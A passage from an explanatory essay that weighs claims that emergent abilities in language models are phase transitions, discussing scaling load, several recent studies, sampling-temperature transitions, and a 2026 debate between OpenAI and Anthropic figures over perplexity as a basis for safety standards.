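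The abrupt appearance of the second group at three layers is not strong evidence either, because depth comes in whole numbers and nobody can measure how steep the change is between two layers and three. In the counting task, one-layer networks were nearly perfect on sequences of the training length but failed on long sequences at every width tested. This suggests a limit on what one-layer networks can learn that adding units does not remove.

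### What grows when a language model grows

Accuracy could serve as a language model's order parameter, since it always runs from 0 to 1, although it can exaggerate small changes. Finding a measure of size and a separate control parameter is harder, because a plot of accuracy against model size gives only one curve.

The usual way of enlarging language models makes the mismatch with the theory clearer. Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors found in 2022 that the best use of a computing budget requires increasing the number of weights and the number of training tokens together (recounted in Anderson, *The Geometry of Thought*, 2026). The following numbers assume 20 tokens per weight and a skill that occurs once in a million tokens.

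| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Examples of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 200,000 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | 2 million |

If tokens per weight correspond to the load α, then α is the same in all three rows. In the solvable models, a jump occurs when α crosses a threshold. A perceptron with a fixed load of 1.2, for example, generalizes poorly at every size. Scaling up a language model in this way would likewise enlarge the system without moving it across a threshold in α. Barbier and colleagues noted that compute-optimal training resembles a fixed load, but the conclusion that it crosses no threshold is an inference from the theory, not a published result.

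Enlarging a system at fixed load can still change its behaviour by making the transition sharper. But in the two-state example, a student above the threshold is in the good state more than half the time at every size, whereas performance on a typical emergent ability starts near chance. This sharpening therefore doesn't explain emergent abilities well.

One reply is that a particular skill does not require more weights in a larger model. In the last column of the table, the number of examples of a fixed skill rises tenfold at each step. If the skill takes 50,000 examples to learn, the smallest model lacks it and the next one has it. The relevant load would then be the number of examples of the skill divided by the number of weights it requires, and scaling does raise that ratio. The reasoning is the same as in the quantization model.

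The reply can explain why an ability appears, but it means that the part of the model that performs the skill has to be large for the transition to be sharp. If a skill needs only a few hundred weights, its learning curve will be rounded like that of a small system, even if the model has billions of other weights. A larger model would reach the threshold, but the transition would be no sharper. To look for a phase transition, researchers would have to enlarge the skill itself, for example by using longer sums, and plot each version against its own load. Bi and colleagues did something similar by training on larger primes, but they kept the network's width fixed.

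Another reply is that many developers now train models on far more tokens per weight than the compute-optimal rule recommends, partly because smaller models cost less to run. Training a model of fixed size on more text does raise α. If researchers did this for several sizes, they could check whether the curves become steeper as size increases. Catteau and colleagues varied the amount of text, but only for BERT-Small. Even with more sizes, the comparison with the physics would be loose, because the tokens in a text are not independent examples and much of their information is redundant.

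### Claims of phase transitions in language models

The physicist Ross McKenzie raises related objections in *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), on the blog Condensed Concepts. Discontinuities exist only in the thermodynamic limit, and plotting data from finite systems to show a transition takes care. Finding the right order parameter is hard even for materials that physicists understand far better than language models, and has sometimes led to a Nobel Prize. It is also unclear what counts as a language model's scale, which could be the number of weights, the amount of data, the computation, the number of layers or the complexity of the training tasks.

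McKenzie does not reject emergence. Researchers in condensed-matter physics also found most new states of matter by accident, so people's surprise at the new abilities of language models is not an argument against emergence. It is not evidence for a phase transition either.

Some recent claims lack the measurements needed to answer McKenzie's objections. Anderson compared how two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, represent more than 25,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning. In legal problems, the number of independent directions needed to describe 95 per cent of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. In mathematics it stayed at 501. Anderson describes legal reasoning as "crystallizing" and calls the change a phase transition, but measurements at only two sizes can't show whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

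Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, rewrite the transformer as a standard model of magnetism. They report one transition as the temperature of text generation varies and another, which they link to new capabilities, as the number of weights varies. Because the number of weights is the control parameter for the second transition, showing that this transition sharpens as the system grows would require some other measure of size.

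Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition during training. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. They periodically had the model generate text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. The ordinary loss curve showed no such transition.

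Hong and Hong's main order parameter describes how evenly the correct words are spread. They split the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. Rare, independent events would give a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio indicates more regular spacing. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret these changes as a reorganization of the model's language.

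A simpler explanation is that the model just got more words right. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The reported exchange can therefore occur without any change in how the words are arranged. Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution of counts departs from that of rare, independent events. This measure also depends on p, so its agreement with the ratio is weaker confirmation than it seems.

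Some measures also got worse before they improved, which Hong and Hong compare to crossing a barrier at a first-order transition. But a model moving from single letters to longer words could temporarily make more kinds of mistakes without any barrier. Their control parameter is training time, so the network never settles at a fixed value of it. They used only one model size and leave finite-size scaling to future work. They also acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and one text. Their experiment shows that average loss can hide a fairly rapid change in a model's output, but it does not show that the change is a phase transition.

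### Transitions in generated text

The term "phase transition" also has a separate, more literal use for the text that a trained model produces. To choose the next token, a program usually divides the model's scores by a sampling temperature T before converting them into probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. Low temperatures tend to produce repetitive text, and high temperatures incoherent text.

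This setting fits the physics better than scaling does. An experimenter can hold the temperature fixed, and the system's size is the length of the text, which can grow without limit. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, describe two earlier reports of transitions. In one, GPT-2's output began to behave deterministically at a temperature of about 0.1. In the other, Nakaishi and co-authors analysed grammatical categories in texts from GPT-2 and Pythia and found that correlations between distant words decayed as a power law near a particular temperature, as correlations in a magnet do at its critical point.

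Kühn and Rosenow show that power-law correlations are not enough to establish a phase transition. They built an artificial language in which each text grows from a single symbol that branches repeatedly, like a topic that divides into subtopics. They could calculate the exact probability of every next token, so they did not need a trained network. In texts of 1,024 tokens, correlations followed an approximate power law at every temperature they tested, with no clear sign of a transition.

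This happens because each time the distance between two tokens doubles, the path connecting them through the branching tree gets two steps longer. If every step weakens the correlation by the same factor, every doubling of the distance also weakens it by a constant factor, so the correlation decays as a power law. A power law in generated text may therefore come from the hierarchical structure of language rather than a critical temperature.

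Another artificial language does seem to have a transition. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) simulated sentences of 16 to 4,096 symbols, using a random grammar in which sentences grow by splitting symbols and neighbouring symbols influence each other. Fluctuations grew with sentence length near a temperature of 0.24, and the curves for different lengths collapsed onto one another after rescaling. Correlations followed a power law at all temperatures below that point, which is typical of a Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition.

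One-dimensional systems with only short-range interactions normally have no phase transition in equilibrium. Toji and colleagues suggest that growth allows a transition in their model, because symbols far apart in a finished sentence may have been neighbours early on. The temperature in their model controls how symbols change while a sentence grows, so it is not the sampling temperature of a language model.

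Neither kind of temperature is related to learning. Changing the sampling temperature does not change a language model's weights. A transition in the model's output would show that one model can produce text in different phases, but not that a larger model gains an ability suddenly.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

Whether average loss can predict abilities became a policy question in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the average loss per token. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for agreed limits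 on how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

Pachocki put the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These small differences compound over a long answer. If the figures are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a typical correct passage of ten tokens ten times as probable, and one of 100 tokens about ten billion times as probable. A smooth decline in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do, as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula also implies. But the average loss cannot be used to predict which abilities will appear at a given value, and no solved model of learning provides a threshold for it.

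Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Kaplan welcomed the proposal but argued that perplexity is a poor measure of a model's full range of capabilities and that developers could game it. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that each company measures loss on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable. Kaplan also warned that limiting this measure alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs, and that this could be more dangerous.

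In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, and so nearly the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference arose after the initial training that perplexity measures. Perplexity alone therefore cannot determine capability, whether abilities appear smoothly or suddenly as it falls.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models that reason step by step and had the same perplexity before post-training. Their scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast over time as those of the best open models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.
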